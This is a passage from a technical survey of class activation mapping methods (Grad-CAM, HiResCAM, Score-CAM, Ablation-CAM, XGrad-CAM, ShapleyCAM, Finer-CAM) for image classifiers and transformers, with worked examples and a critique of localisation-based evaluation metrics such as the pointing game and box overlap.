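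The score is easy to misread because it compares lengths, which are calculated from squared values. A score of 22.7 means that the dead zone holds about 5% of the map's squared heat. This is still a clear failure, since the dead zone should hold none. If the heat lies on a recognisable animal, a viewer would have no reason to doubt it, and a test based on overlap with objects could reward it.

HiResCAM scored zero because every slope in the bottom nine rows is zero. LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test, would score zero for the same reason. The experiment measures only heat where there should be none, so it does not test whether a method divides heat correctly among the positions the network uses.

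### From positions to pixels

HiResCAM makes a different error in the same experiment. After upsampling, its maps are blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. The dead zone covers only 24% of the image, so the other 37% is made up of pixels that can affect the score but that HiResCAM can never highlight.

A Grad-CAM heatmap can miss pixels the network used because each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on a 196-pixel-wide patch of the image, called its receptive field. The fifth row of the activation grid sits over pixel rows 65 to 80, and upsampling spreads its heat only down to row 88, but its receptive fields reach down to row 170.

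HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the feature maps, so it does not identify which pixels within a receptive field produced the activation. Placing the heat over the middle of the receptive field is often reasonable, because a pixel there can influence the activation through many more paths than a pixel at the edge.

Attention makes a highlighted position a less reliable guide to which part of the image the network used, because it can carry information from any patch to any other in a single step. For example, an image might have two patches, one on an object with a value of 10 and one on the background with a value of 0. If an attention layer gives each position 60% of its own value and 40% of the other's, the values become 6 and 4. If the score is their average, 5, HiResCAM attributes 3 to the object's position and 2 to the background's. These contributions add up exactly to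 the score, but the background patch contributed nothing, since both values would fall to zero if the object were removed.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) found signs of this in trained networks. The study applied each network's final classification layer to every position separately, so each grid cell got its own predicted class. It then counted the ImageNet images in which at least one cell outside the annotated boxes was assigned the object's class, and repeated the count after covering the object.

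| Network | Whole image (%) | Object covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| EfficientNet | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 90.3 | 37.9 |

Swin and MaxViT are transformers that keep a spatial grid, and the other three networks are convolutional. In both transformers, a background cell usually predicted the object's class, but most of these predictions depended on the object being visible. Karjauv attributes this to attention, which spreads information about the object across the grid. A highlighted background cell in such a network is therefore poor evidence that the network used the background.

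Convolutional networks also have this problem because their receptive fields overlap. EfficientNet's figure fell by more than half when the object was covered, while ResNet-50's fell by only about six percentage points. The networks may have made the remaining predictions from context, such as water around a boat, but the covering patch could also have revealed something about the object's shape.

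### CAM-type maps for vision transformers

A plain vision transformer (ViT) represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. To apply Grad-CAM, a researcher arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each position in the list as a channel.

Many ViTs also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and is the only token that the final classification layer receives. The patch tokens at the output of the last block therefore can't affect the score, so their slopes are all zero. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Grad-CAM maps can become nearly blank in the last layer for this reason. A blank map correctly gives no heat to unused positions, but it doesn't show which positions the network used.

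One workaround is to compute the channel weights from the score's gradients with respect to the class token and apply them to the patch tokens. At the output of the last block, this produces a visible map, but the positions it highlights cannot affect the score. The objection is weaker in earlier blocks, where the patch tokens influence the class token.

Wall and colleagues explain that a map can be taken from six places within a block, and that the weights can be obtained in two ways. ViT-B/16, a standard model with 12 blocks, therefore has 144 possible "Grad-CAM" maps for one image and class. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. However, this was only one photograph, and a plausible map may not be faithful.

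They also examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, such as Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that described one. The sample covers only a few publication venues, but it suggests that readers often cannot tell how a published transformer heatmap was computed.

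*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to late attention blocks of a ViT and obtained mostly "nonsense results" that seemed unrelated to the image. The few good maps came from blocks that the review had selected for particular images.

Transformers that keep a spatial grid may suit Grad-CAM better. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They deleted the most highlighted pixels first and measured the area under the network's confidence curve, where a lower area suggests a better map. Swin and two convolutional networks, all with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. A plain ViT scored 0.211 with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers.

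This is limited support for using Grad-CAM on Swin. Swin's final grid in the experiment was only 2 by 2, and the ranking of the networks reversed when Jia and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros. A method that needs no access to the network's internals scored about 0.1 on all the networks, better than any of these maps.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, a CAM-type map designed specifically for transformers that shows both support for a class and evidence against it. Its test removes 196 image patches one at a time and compares removing the least important first with removing the most important first. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382 (higher is better), compared with 0.369 for AGCAM, an earlier CAM-type method, and 0.269 for attention rollout. AGCAM had therefore already achieved most of the gain over rollout.

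HiResCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM does not seem to carry over automatically to transformers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared the two on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Patches were removed in the order each method ranked them, by blocking them inside the attention calculation, which avoids adding artificial colours to the scan. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.336 for Grad-CAM, 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. Grad-CAM also did better when patches were restored to an empty scan, with an area of 0.637 against 0.583, where higher is better.

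Averaging the slopes may remove noise that HiResCAM keeps, but Poolpol and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results come from one transformer with an accuracy of 57% and a test set of 116 samples. The difference almost disappeared when they blacked out patches instead, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.347, HiResCAM 0.358 and the random order 0.355.

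## Weights found by testing the network, and maps that compare classes

Grad-CAM's channel weight is a slope, so it describes how the class score would respond to a very small change in a feature map. A more direct test of how much a channel matters is to make a large change, such as deleting its feature map, and measure how the score changes.

### When slopes mislead

The slope can be near zero for an important channel if the score has levelled off, or saturated. For example, if the score is min(1, a), where a is the channel's activation, the slope at a = 2 is zero, even though deleting the channel would lower the score from 1 to 0.

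Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, cite saturation as one reason to avoid gradients. They also describe a problem they call false confidence. For one image, they took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and, for each one, masked the image to show only the region where that map was active. The map with the largest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score least.

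This comparison uses only one image and is not quite fair. A channel's effect on the score depends on both its weight and the size of its activations, but the masks discard that size because each one runs from 0 to 1. The slope also describes the effect of a small change to the complete image, whereas the masked score measures the network's response to one region by itself.

### Score-CAM masks the image

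Score-CAM uses the masked score as the basis for its channel weights.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the places where the channel is inactive, and run the result through the network.
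4. Read the class score and subtract the score for a baseline image, such as a black one.
5. Apply a softmax across the channels, which makes all the weights positive and their sum 1.
6. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and apply a ReLU.

The softmax in step 5 can give one channel most of the weight. If three masked images score 10, 8 and 3 for "cat", the weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001, so the heatmap is mostly the first channel's feature map. The baseline score has no effect, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. In Grad-CAM, a negative weight on a channel for dog muzzles can remove the dog from the cat map, but the lowest weight Score-CAM can give that channel is close to zero.

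Wang and colleagues show that the softmax helps separate classes. In their example, the map for "tiger cat" covered both a dog and a cat without the softmax, but only the cat with it. In another photograph, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, but Score-CAM still marked the right animal for each class.

Score-CAM weights each channel by testing the image region where the channel is active, not the channel itself. Two channels with the same pattern of activation produce the same mask and therefore get the same weight, even if one raises the score for "cat" and the other lowers it. Wang and colleagues report a lower average drop for Score-CAM than for Grad-CAM (31.5% against 47.8%), but this measure favours methods that, like Score-CAM, choose their weights by keeping part of the image and reading the output.

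### Ablation-CAM deletes a channel

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and leaves the image alone. *Cluster-CAM* gives the weight as

α_k^c = (y^c − y_k^c)/y^c,

where y_k^c is the class score without channel k. In the small network, deleting A1 lowers the cat score from 8 to −4, so its weight is 12/8 = 1.5. Deleting A2 raises the score to 12, so its weight is −4/8 = −0.5. The weighted sum is [6, −1.5; −0.5, 3], and the ReLU turns it into [6, 0; 0, 3].

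After rescaling, this is identical to the Grad-CAM map, including the misplaced heat at the bottom right.

Dividing by the class score y^c does not change the displayed map if the score is positive, but reverses the sign of every weight if it is negative. For example, if a class has a score of −2 and deleting a channel that supports it lowers the score to −5, the channel's weight is 3/(−2) = −1.5, so the channel counts against the class in the map.

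Ablation-CAM also differs from CAM on a network that ends in global average pooling. Deleting a channel from such a network lowers the class score by the channel's trained weight times its mean activation. Ablation-CAM multiplies this drop by the channel's feature map, so the activations count twice. If two channels have the same trained weight but one has activations twice as large, that channel appears four times as bright as the other in Ablation-CAM and twice as bright in CAM.

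### The axioms behind XGrad-CAM

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, derive their weights from two requirements. Conservation requires the values in the map to add up to the class score. Sensitivity requires the total heat from each channel to equal the drop in score that deleting the channel would cause. Their method, XGrad-CAM, satisfies both only approximately. Its weight is an average of the slopes in which positions with larger activations count for more:

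α_k^c = Σ_i Σ_j (A^k_ij/T_k) ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij,

where T_k is the total activation of map k. Multiplying this weight by T_k gives the sum of slope times activation over the channel. In a ReLU network, Fu and colleagues note, these sums add up to the class score minus a bias term, so conservation holds apart from that term. Sensitivity also holds if deleting one channel leaves the bias term and the slopes of all the other channels unchanged. In other words, the channels must not interact.

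The small network has no bias or interactions, so XGrad-CAM satisfies both axioms there before the final ReLU. The cat weights are 12/6 = 2 and −4/4 = −1, and the map is [8, −3; −1, 4], which sums to the cat score of 8. But the bottom-right value is 4, even though that position contributes 0 to the score. This can happen because the axioms determine each channel's total in the map but not how that total is spread across positions.

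The final ReLU then breaks conservation by removing the negative cells, which raises the total to 12. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) makes a similar objection to CAM. It points out that CAM leaves positions with negative values blank, which violates a weaker form of sensitivity that only requires some heat at every position that affects the output.

XGrad-CAM can also become unstable when T_k is close to zero. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) tested it on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On VGG-16, with feature maps taken after the ReLU, its average drop was 20.4%, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 22.7%. On ResNet-18, with maps taken directly from the last convolutional layer, before normalisation and the ReLU, its average drop was 48.4%, much worse than Grad-CAM's 20.0%. A likely reason is that these maps contain negative values, which can nearly cancel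 the positive ones in T_k.

### ShapleyCAM and the order in which parts are added

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the payoff of a joint effort among its players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the resulting increase in payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all possible orders of joining. The values always add up to the total payoff minus the payoff with no players.

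Cai treats the activations of all channels at each position in the feature grid as one player. An exact calculation for a 7-by-7 grid would have to consider 2^49, or about 560 trillion, subsets of positions, so Cai approximates the payoff with a Taylor expansion around the complete set of activations. If the expansion keeps only first-order terms, each position's Shapley value is the sum over channels of slope times activation, and these values form the HiResCAM map. Averaging each channel's slopes over positions before multiplying gives Grad-CAM.

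ShapleyCAM adds the next term of the expansion, which accounts for curvature. It replaces the slopes with

U′ − ½ XᵀH,

where U is the payoff, U′ its list of slopes, X the list of all activations and H the matrix of second derivatives. It then averages these corrected slopes within each channel, as Grad-CAM does. A variant called ShapleyCAM-H keeps them separate for each position. Neither version has to compute H in full, because one extra backward pass gives the product XᵀH.

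The correction can have only a small effect in many networks, because a class score built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling has zero curvature almost everywhere, as the analysis of Grad-CAM++ showed. Cai's payoff has some curvature because it adds the logarithm of the class probability to the class score, but this curvature fades as the probability of one class approaches 1. In Cai's test of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the average drop was 13.85% for ShapleyCAM and 13.84% for Grad-CAM. ShapleyCAM did slightly better on a combined score that also rewards compact and consistent maps (78.77 against 78.64).

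### Interactions between channels, and the cost of testing them

Two small examples show how the methods treat channels that interact. Let a and b be the activations of two channels, both equal to 1. In the first, the score is min(1, a + b), so either channel is enough. In the second, it is ReLU(a + b − 1), so both are necessary. The score is 1 in each case, and the table gives the importance of one channel under four measures.

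| Measure | Either channel is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Slope times activation | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when the channel is deleted | 0 | 1 |
| Score with the channel alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Deleting one channel at a time solves the problem of a single saturated channel, but not of two channels that can replace each other. Ablation-CAM would give both a weight of zero, since deleting either leaves the other to maintain the score. Score-CAM resembles the third row, although its masks alter the whole image, not just one channel. It gives full credit to each of two interchangeable channels, but none to a channel that affects the score only in combination with others.

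The Shapley value divides the credit evenly in both cases. With the score itself as the payoff, ShapleyCAM's formula would instead return the first row, because neither score has any curvature at these activations. A Taylor expansion around the complete image can be very inaccurate when whole parts are removed.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) deals with saturation by averaging Grad-CAM maps for several copies of the image, ranging from a baseline to full strength. If the activations grew in proportion to the image's strength, this would give a value of ½ in both examples, since the slope is 1 for half of the range and 0 for the other half. Each copy requires another forward and backward pass.

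For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, with 512 channels, the methods need the following passes per image.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM | 1 | 1 partial |
| ShapleyCAM | 1 | 2 partial |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 full and 512 partial | None |
| Score-CAM | 513 | None |

Ablation-CAM's partial passes can take little computation. Deleting a feature map does not affect earlier layers, so the software can store their output and rerun only the later layers. In VGG-16 these are mainly the fully connected layers, which perform less than 1% of the network's multiplications, so all 512 partial passes take about as much arithmetic as four full ones. Score-CAM changes the image, so it has to run the whole network each time. Cai reports that Score-CAM would take more than 32 hours to process the ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50, compared with 40 minutes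 for ShapleyCAM and 30 for Grad-CAM.

*Cluster-CAM* reduces the number of passes by grouping similar feature maps and using the average of each group as a mask. This assumes that feature maps with similar patterns also have similar effects on the class. Its heatmap is a weighted difference between the group with the highest masked score and the group with the lowest. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines score-based and gradient-based weights to make the maps more faithful.

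### The airliner that looked like a cat and a dog

Even with a better measure of channel importance, a map explains only one class score, whereas a classifier chooses a class by comparing scores. For example, VGG-16 classified the altered photograph from Selvaraju and colleagues as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, but the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the animals.

The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their class scores, so we can calculate score differences from the published probabilities. After the alteration, "boxer" had a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The airliner score was therefore about 46 above the score for boxer and 37 above that for tiger cat.

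A rise in the airliner score cannot explain all of this, because it would lower both animals' probabilities by the same factor. "Boxer" was more likely than "tiger cat" in the original photograph, but afterwards "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times as likely as "boxer". The difference between their scores must have changed by more than 8.7, so at least one score changed by more than 4.3.

Selvaraju and colleagues call this result robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is to locate the animals. The maps also plausibly show which regions still supported "boxer" and "tiger cat". But they do not show why the network predicted "airliner", or even that its prediction had changed. Nie and colleagues treated a similar result, with the altered panda, as evidence against guided backpropagation.

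A map for "airliner" would be more relevant to the decision, and a map of the difference between the airliner and boxer scores would be even more relevant. Selvaraju and colleagues' figure shows neither map. Such a map might be hard to read, since the alteration was imperceptible and may have been spread over the whole picture.

### Explaining a difference between scores

Suppose a blue body adds 5 to the scores of two bird species, and a wing marking adds 1 to the score of the first species only, so the scores are 6 and 5. A map that divides the first species' score among the image regions makes the body five times as bright as the marking. But the body adds 5 − 5 = 0 to the difference between the scores, while the marking adds 1 − 0 = 1. If these were the only two species, the marking would raise the probability of the first from 50% to 73%, and the body would have no effect on it.

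Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, apply this idea to classes that look alike. They replace the class score y^c with y^c − γy^d, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so for Grad-CAM the new channel weight is

α_k^c − γα_k^d.

The calculation doesn't need an image of the rival class, and it also works with LayerCAM and Score-CAM. Setting γ to 0 gives the original method. By default, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and average the weights over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. This gives the same map as comparing once with the average score of those three classes.

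The default γ = 0.6 only partly removes shared evidence. The blue body contributes 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 and the wing marking contributes 1, so the body is still twice as bright. The two are equally bright at γ = 0.8, and the body disappears only at γ = 1.

Subtracting one finished heatmap from another gives a different result. In the small network, the Grad-CAM values at the top left are 3 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" before the ReLU, a difference of 4. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the finished maps differ by 3. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, direct subtraction also produced noisier maps.

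Grad-CAM itself compares classes if it uses the class probability instead of the class score. In Cai's photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, the ordinary map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, while the probability-based map did not. Cai calls the ordinary map incorrect, but it was faithful to the tiger cat score if the dog's features raised that score.

When ResNet-18 classified one picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the gradients were so small that the probability-based map failed to mark the animal. Cai's combined payoff avoids this failure by adding the ordinary map, but the comparison between classes then contributes almost nothing when the probability is this high. The strength of Finer-CAM's comparison doesn't depend on the predicted probability.

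### How much Finer-CAM gains

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on five collections of similar-looking classes. For each collection, they trained one linear layer on top of the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. To score a map, they masked the 5% of pixels with the most heat and measured the "relative drop", which is how much more the probability of the target class fell than that of the most similar class. They also measured the share of the heat inside the box where annotators had drawn one.

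| Collection | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Heat in box, Grad-CAM | Heat in box, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – |

The relative drop rose by 9% to 16%. Adding the comparison raised it in 59 of 60 cases across two networks, three CAM-type methods and two masking levels. But the gain is modest, and the measure gives higher scores for what Finer-CAM is designed to do. An ordinary deletion test, which tracks only the target class, showed almost no difference. On Birds-525, Grad-CAM scored 0.079 and Finer-CAM 0.076, where lower is better, and on FishVista Grad-CAM did slightly better.

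The choice of comparison class changed both the score and the map. On Birds-525, comparing the target with the network's second most likely class gave a relative drop of 0.198. Using the third gave 0.178, and using the fourth gave 0.174, which matched Grad-CAM without any comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second class directly optimises the measure, so these figures do not show that it is the best choice for every purpose.

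For a picture of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest. The comparative map highlighted the wing when the siskin was compared with the Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it was compared with the canary, and the back when it was compared with the bananaquit. All three maps could be right, since different features separate the siskin from each of these birds. A comparative map is therefore hard to interpret unless its caption names the class used for comparison.

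### What a comparison leaves out

Evidence shared by the two classes being compared can determine which class the network predicts, even though it does not separate those two. Suppose the blue bird example includes a third species with a score of 3, which the blue body does not affect. The first species then has a probability of about 71%. Without the body, the three scores would be 1, 0 and 3, and the first species' probability would fall to about 11%. A full comparison between the first two species would leave out the blue body, even though it kept the third species from having the highest score.

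Comparing classes can also hide a shortcut. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach behind a bird and Finer-CAM did not. They count this as an improvement and suggest that the rival classes share a similar background. But if the network used the beach as evidence for several shore birds, a user looking for unwanted cues would need to see it. Removing the background from the map also puts more heat inside the annotators' box, so the localisation score can rise when the map hides a shortcut.

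A region can also be hot in a comparative map either because it supports the target class or because it counts against the rival. If γ is 1, a region that adds 3 to the target's score looks the same as one that subtracts 3 from the rival's. In the small network, the top left favours "cat" over "dog" by 16, of which 12 is support for "cat" and 4 is evidence against "dog". Separate maps for each class would distinguish the two if they included negative values.

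Zhang and colleagues found that Finer-CAM may do no better than the original method when no other class resembles the target. It also did not help in cases where Grad-CAM highlighted large areas away from the object, often because the network had chosen the wrong class.

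## Scoring maps against object annotations

When Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM++, they noted that researchers judged maps mainly by asking people or by a localisation score, such as the overlap with annotated boxes. They warned that either method may not reflect the factors behind the network's decision.

The argument for using such scores to judge explanations is that a network that correctly labels a picture "dog" probably based that label on the dog, so a faithful map should lie on the dog. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) relies on this reasoning when it treats overlap with the target object as a reasonable expectation for a dependable map.

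A classifier can label an image correctly using evidence that lies outside the object. The Fisher vector classifier that recognised boats by the water was often right. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) give milder cases in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Their map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, since the two usually appear together, and skis and ski poles caused a similar error. Another of their networks, trained on about 18,000 tags from stock photographs, produced a map for "father" that concentrated on the child. Scored against a box round the man, that map would be a miss, although a child is good evidence that a man is a father.

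Context can even make it impossible to separate an object from the background. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, prove this for an ideal classifier that gives each image patch the true probability that the image contains the class. A threshold on these probabilities can recover the object only if every object patch scores at least as high as every background patch.

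Suppose 10 patches in a collection show webbed feet, 6 of them in duck pictures, and 100 patches show water, 80 of them in duck pictures. The feet then score 0.6 and the water 0.8, so any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. Adding pictures without ducks that contain another 100 patches of water would lower the water's score to 80/200 = 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would then keep the feet and exclude the water. Choe and colleagues recommend adding such pictures. They attribute the problem to duck pictures showing less of the feet than of the water, but webbed feet that occurred only in duck pictures would score 1 however rare they were.

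The premise also fails for a classifier that recognises dogs only by their heads. Its map omits the body, and how much this lowers the map's score depends on the metric.

### Three scores on one small map

Suppose an image has 16 cells and its heatmap is

[0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 8, 4, 0; 0, 4, 2, 2; 0, 0, 0, 0].

The annotators' box covers the first three columns of the two middle rows, which is 6 cells.

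To measure box overlap, the software keeps the cells above a chosen fraction of the map's maximum, draws the tightest box around the largest connected group, and computes that box's intersection over union (IoU) with the annotators' box. A box usually passes if its IoU is at least 0.5. With a threshold of 20%, 5 cells remain and the drawn box covers the last three columns of the middle rows. The two boxes share 4 cells and together cover 8, so the IoU is 0.5, which just passes. At 40%, the drawn box shrinks to 4 cells, all inside the annotators' box, and the IoU rises to 4/6, or 0.67. At 60%, only the cell with the highest value remains, and the IoU falls to 1/6.

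Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game, which uses only the map's highest-valued point. It counts a hit if that point lies on an annotated object of the named class and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses for each class, averaged over the classes. The small map scores a hit because its highest value, 8, lies inside the box.

Energy-based pointing, from Wang and colleagues' paper on Score-CAM, is the share of the total heat that falls inside the box. Here it is 18/20, or 90%.

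If the classifier uses only the dog's head, and the head fills a fifth of the dog's box, a map that covers exactly the head has an overlap of 0.2 and fails. The same map scores a hit in the pointing game and 100% in energy-based pointing. However, those two measures are too lenient, because a map with a single hot pixel anywhere on the dog would also get full marks on both. *CAMERAS* (2021) criticises the pointing game for ignoring everything except the maximum. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version that counts every point above a threshold, set so that these points hold a chosen share of the heat.

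Small changes in how a metric is defined can reverse a ranking. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied networks that first predict named concepts, such as "horn", and then use them to predict the class. The researchers call agreement between maps and masks a form of faithfulness. On concept maps, the earlier method CSS had a higher intersection over union than SL-CBM (17.13% against 16.21%), but SL-CBM had a higher "compact" intersection over union (44.57% against 39.32%). The compact version divides the shared area by only the area the map marks, to stop large marked regions from inflating the score. However, it no longer penalises a map for missing most of the object.

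### What guessing achieves

If an object fills 60% of a picture, a random point hits it 60% of the time. A uniform map has 60% of its heat inside the object, and a box around the whole picture has an overlap of 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so guessing the centre does better than guessing at random.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. They used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO, which has 80 object categories and often several in one image. They also reported results for a difficult subset, where objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The table gives percentage accuracy on GoogLeNet. The last row, c-MWP, is a version of excitation backpropagation that, for example, subtracts a map for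 "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant".

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Plain gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| c-MWP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

CAM scored 80.8% on VOC, only 11.3 points above the 69.5% scored by always choosing the image's centre. On another network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly below the centre point. The scoring was also lenient for small objects. To be fair to CAM's coarse maps, Zhang, Lin and colleagues widened each annotated region by 15 pixels on every side, which turns a 30-pixel square into a 60-pixel square with four times the area.

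The difficult subset is relevant to class discrimination because a method that highlighted the same object for every class would often miss there. On the difficult VOC images, the deconvnet beat the centre point by only 6.8 percentage points, which is consistent with its insensitivity to class. The plain gradient came within 0.5 points of CAM, after Zhang, Lin and colleagues blurred its map slightly before taking the maximum. Its peak therefore landed on the named class about as often as CAM's despite the noise in the map, although a viewer may still find the rest of the map hard to read.

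Zhang, Lin and colleagues then tested box overlap on ImageNet, using GoogLeNet and a threshold tuned separately for each method, and the ranking changed. The plain gradient's error was 41.6%, CAM's was 48.1%, and that of c-MWP, the best method at pointing, was 57.0%. Excitation backpropagation without c-MWP's subtraction had the lowest error of the methods they ran, 38.7%. They explain that the subtraction usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, which helps with pointing but hurts box overlap.

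For energy-based pointing, the published figures vary more between papers than between methods. *IS-CAM* (2020) and *Shap-CAM* (2022) each used VGG-16 and 2,000 random ImageNet images, though *Shap-CAM* considered only images with one box for the class. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* used 1,000 images. These are the shares of heat inside the box, in per cent:

| Paper | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
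|---|---|---|---|
| *IS-CAM* | 42.69 | 42.87 | 43.07 |
| *Shap-CAM* | 39.95 | 40.16 | 40.10 |
| *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* | 47.76 | 49.14 | 51.14 |

Wang and colleagues report more than 60% for Score-CAM. Its score ranges from 40% to over 60% depending on the paper, so scores cannot be compared across papers. The differences within the first two rows are too small to matter. On ResNet-18, *Shap-CAM* found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of the other two. An average share also means little without the average box size, since a uniform map would score exactly the average fraction of the image that the boxes cover.

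### The localisation results of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Selvaraju and colleagues compared the top-1 localisation error of Grad-CAM and other methods on the ImageNet validation set. This error counts wrong classes as well as wrong boxes, so the last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of correctly classified images with a wrong box. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Localisation error | Classification error | Wrong box when the class is right |
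|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51 | 30.38 | 37.5 |
| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.20 | 33.40 | 35.7 |
| Plain gradient on VGG-16 | 61.12 | 30.38 | 44.2 |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92 | 30.38 | 58.2 |

(The design tests described earlier started from an error of 59.65% for standard Grad-CAM, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.)

Grad-CAM's lead of 0.69 points over CAM comes from the extra classification errors of CAM's modified network. When the class was right, CAM's boxes failed slightly less often. CAM also had the lower error with five guesses, at 45.14% against 46.41%. The result supports Selvaraju and colleagues' claim that Grad-CAM localises about as well as CAM without retraining, but it does not show that Grad-CAM's maps are better. Grad-CAM's lead over the plain gradient is larger and cannot come from classification, because both methods were applied to the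 same network.

Selvaraju and colleagues also changed the pointing game. The original uses only classes present in the image, so it doesn't test how a method handles absent classes. In their version, the method makes a map for each of the network's five most likely classes and may reject a class if its map's maximum is below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

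This reverses the order in the original game, where c-MWP scored 53.8% on COCO and CAM scored 41.6%. Selvaraju and colleagues used the GoogLeNet that Zhang, Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned on COCO. Because GoogLeNet ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM and CAM peak at the same point at its last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from rejecting absent classes. Suppose two of the five classes are present. A method that finds one of them and rejects all three absent classes scores 4/5, while a method that finds both but rejects only one absent class scores 3/5. The values of a c-MWP map come from subtracting one set of probabilities from another, and some are nearly always positive, so the map's maximum may be a poor indicator of whether the class is present. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions for absent classes. Both versions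 of the game are reasonable, but the newer one measures the rejection of absent classes as well as pointing.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set, using a fine-tuned VGG-16. They rescaled each map to the range 0 to 1 and marked every pixel above a threshold. They then divided the marked area inside the annotated boxes by the area of the boxes plus the marked area outside them.

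| Threshold | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0, the pixels with any heat match the boxes almost equally well for both methods. The difference grows as the threshold rises. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take this as support for their view that Grad-CAM's heat on objects is generally weaker. They used the same threshold for both methods to be fair, but a shared threshold can favour one of them.

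### Thresholds and tuning

Suppose a row of four cells has heat [1, 0.49, 0.16, 0.04] and an object covers the first three. A threshold of 0.3 keeps two cells, so the overlap is 2/3. Replacing every value with its square root gives [1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2], and the same threshold now keeps three cells, so the overlap is 1. The cells are still in the same order, so the second map contains nothing new. A threshold of 0.1 would also have given the first map an overlap of 1.

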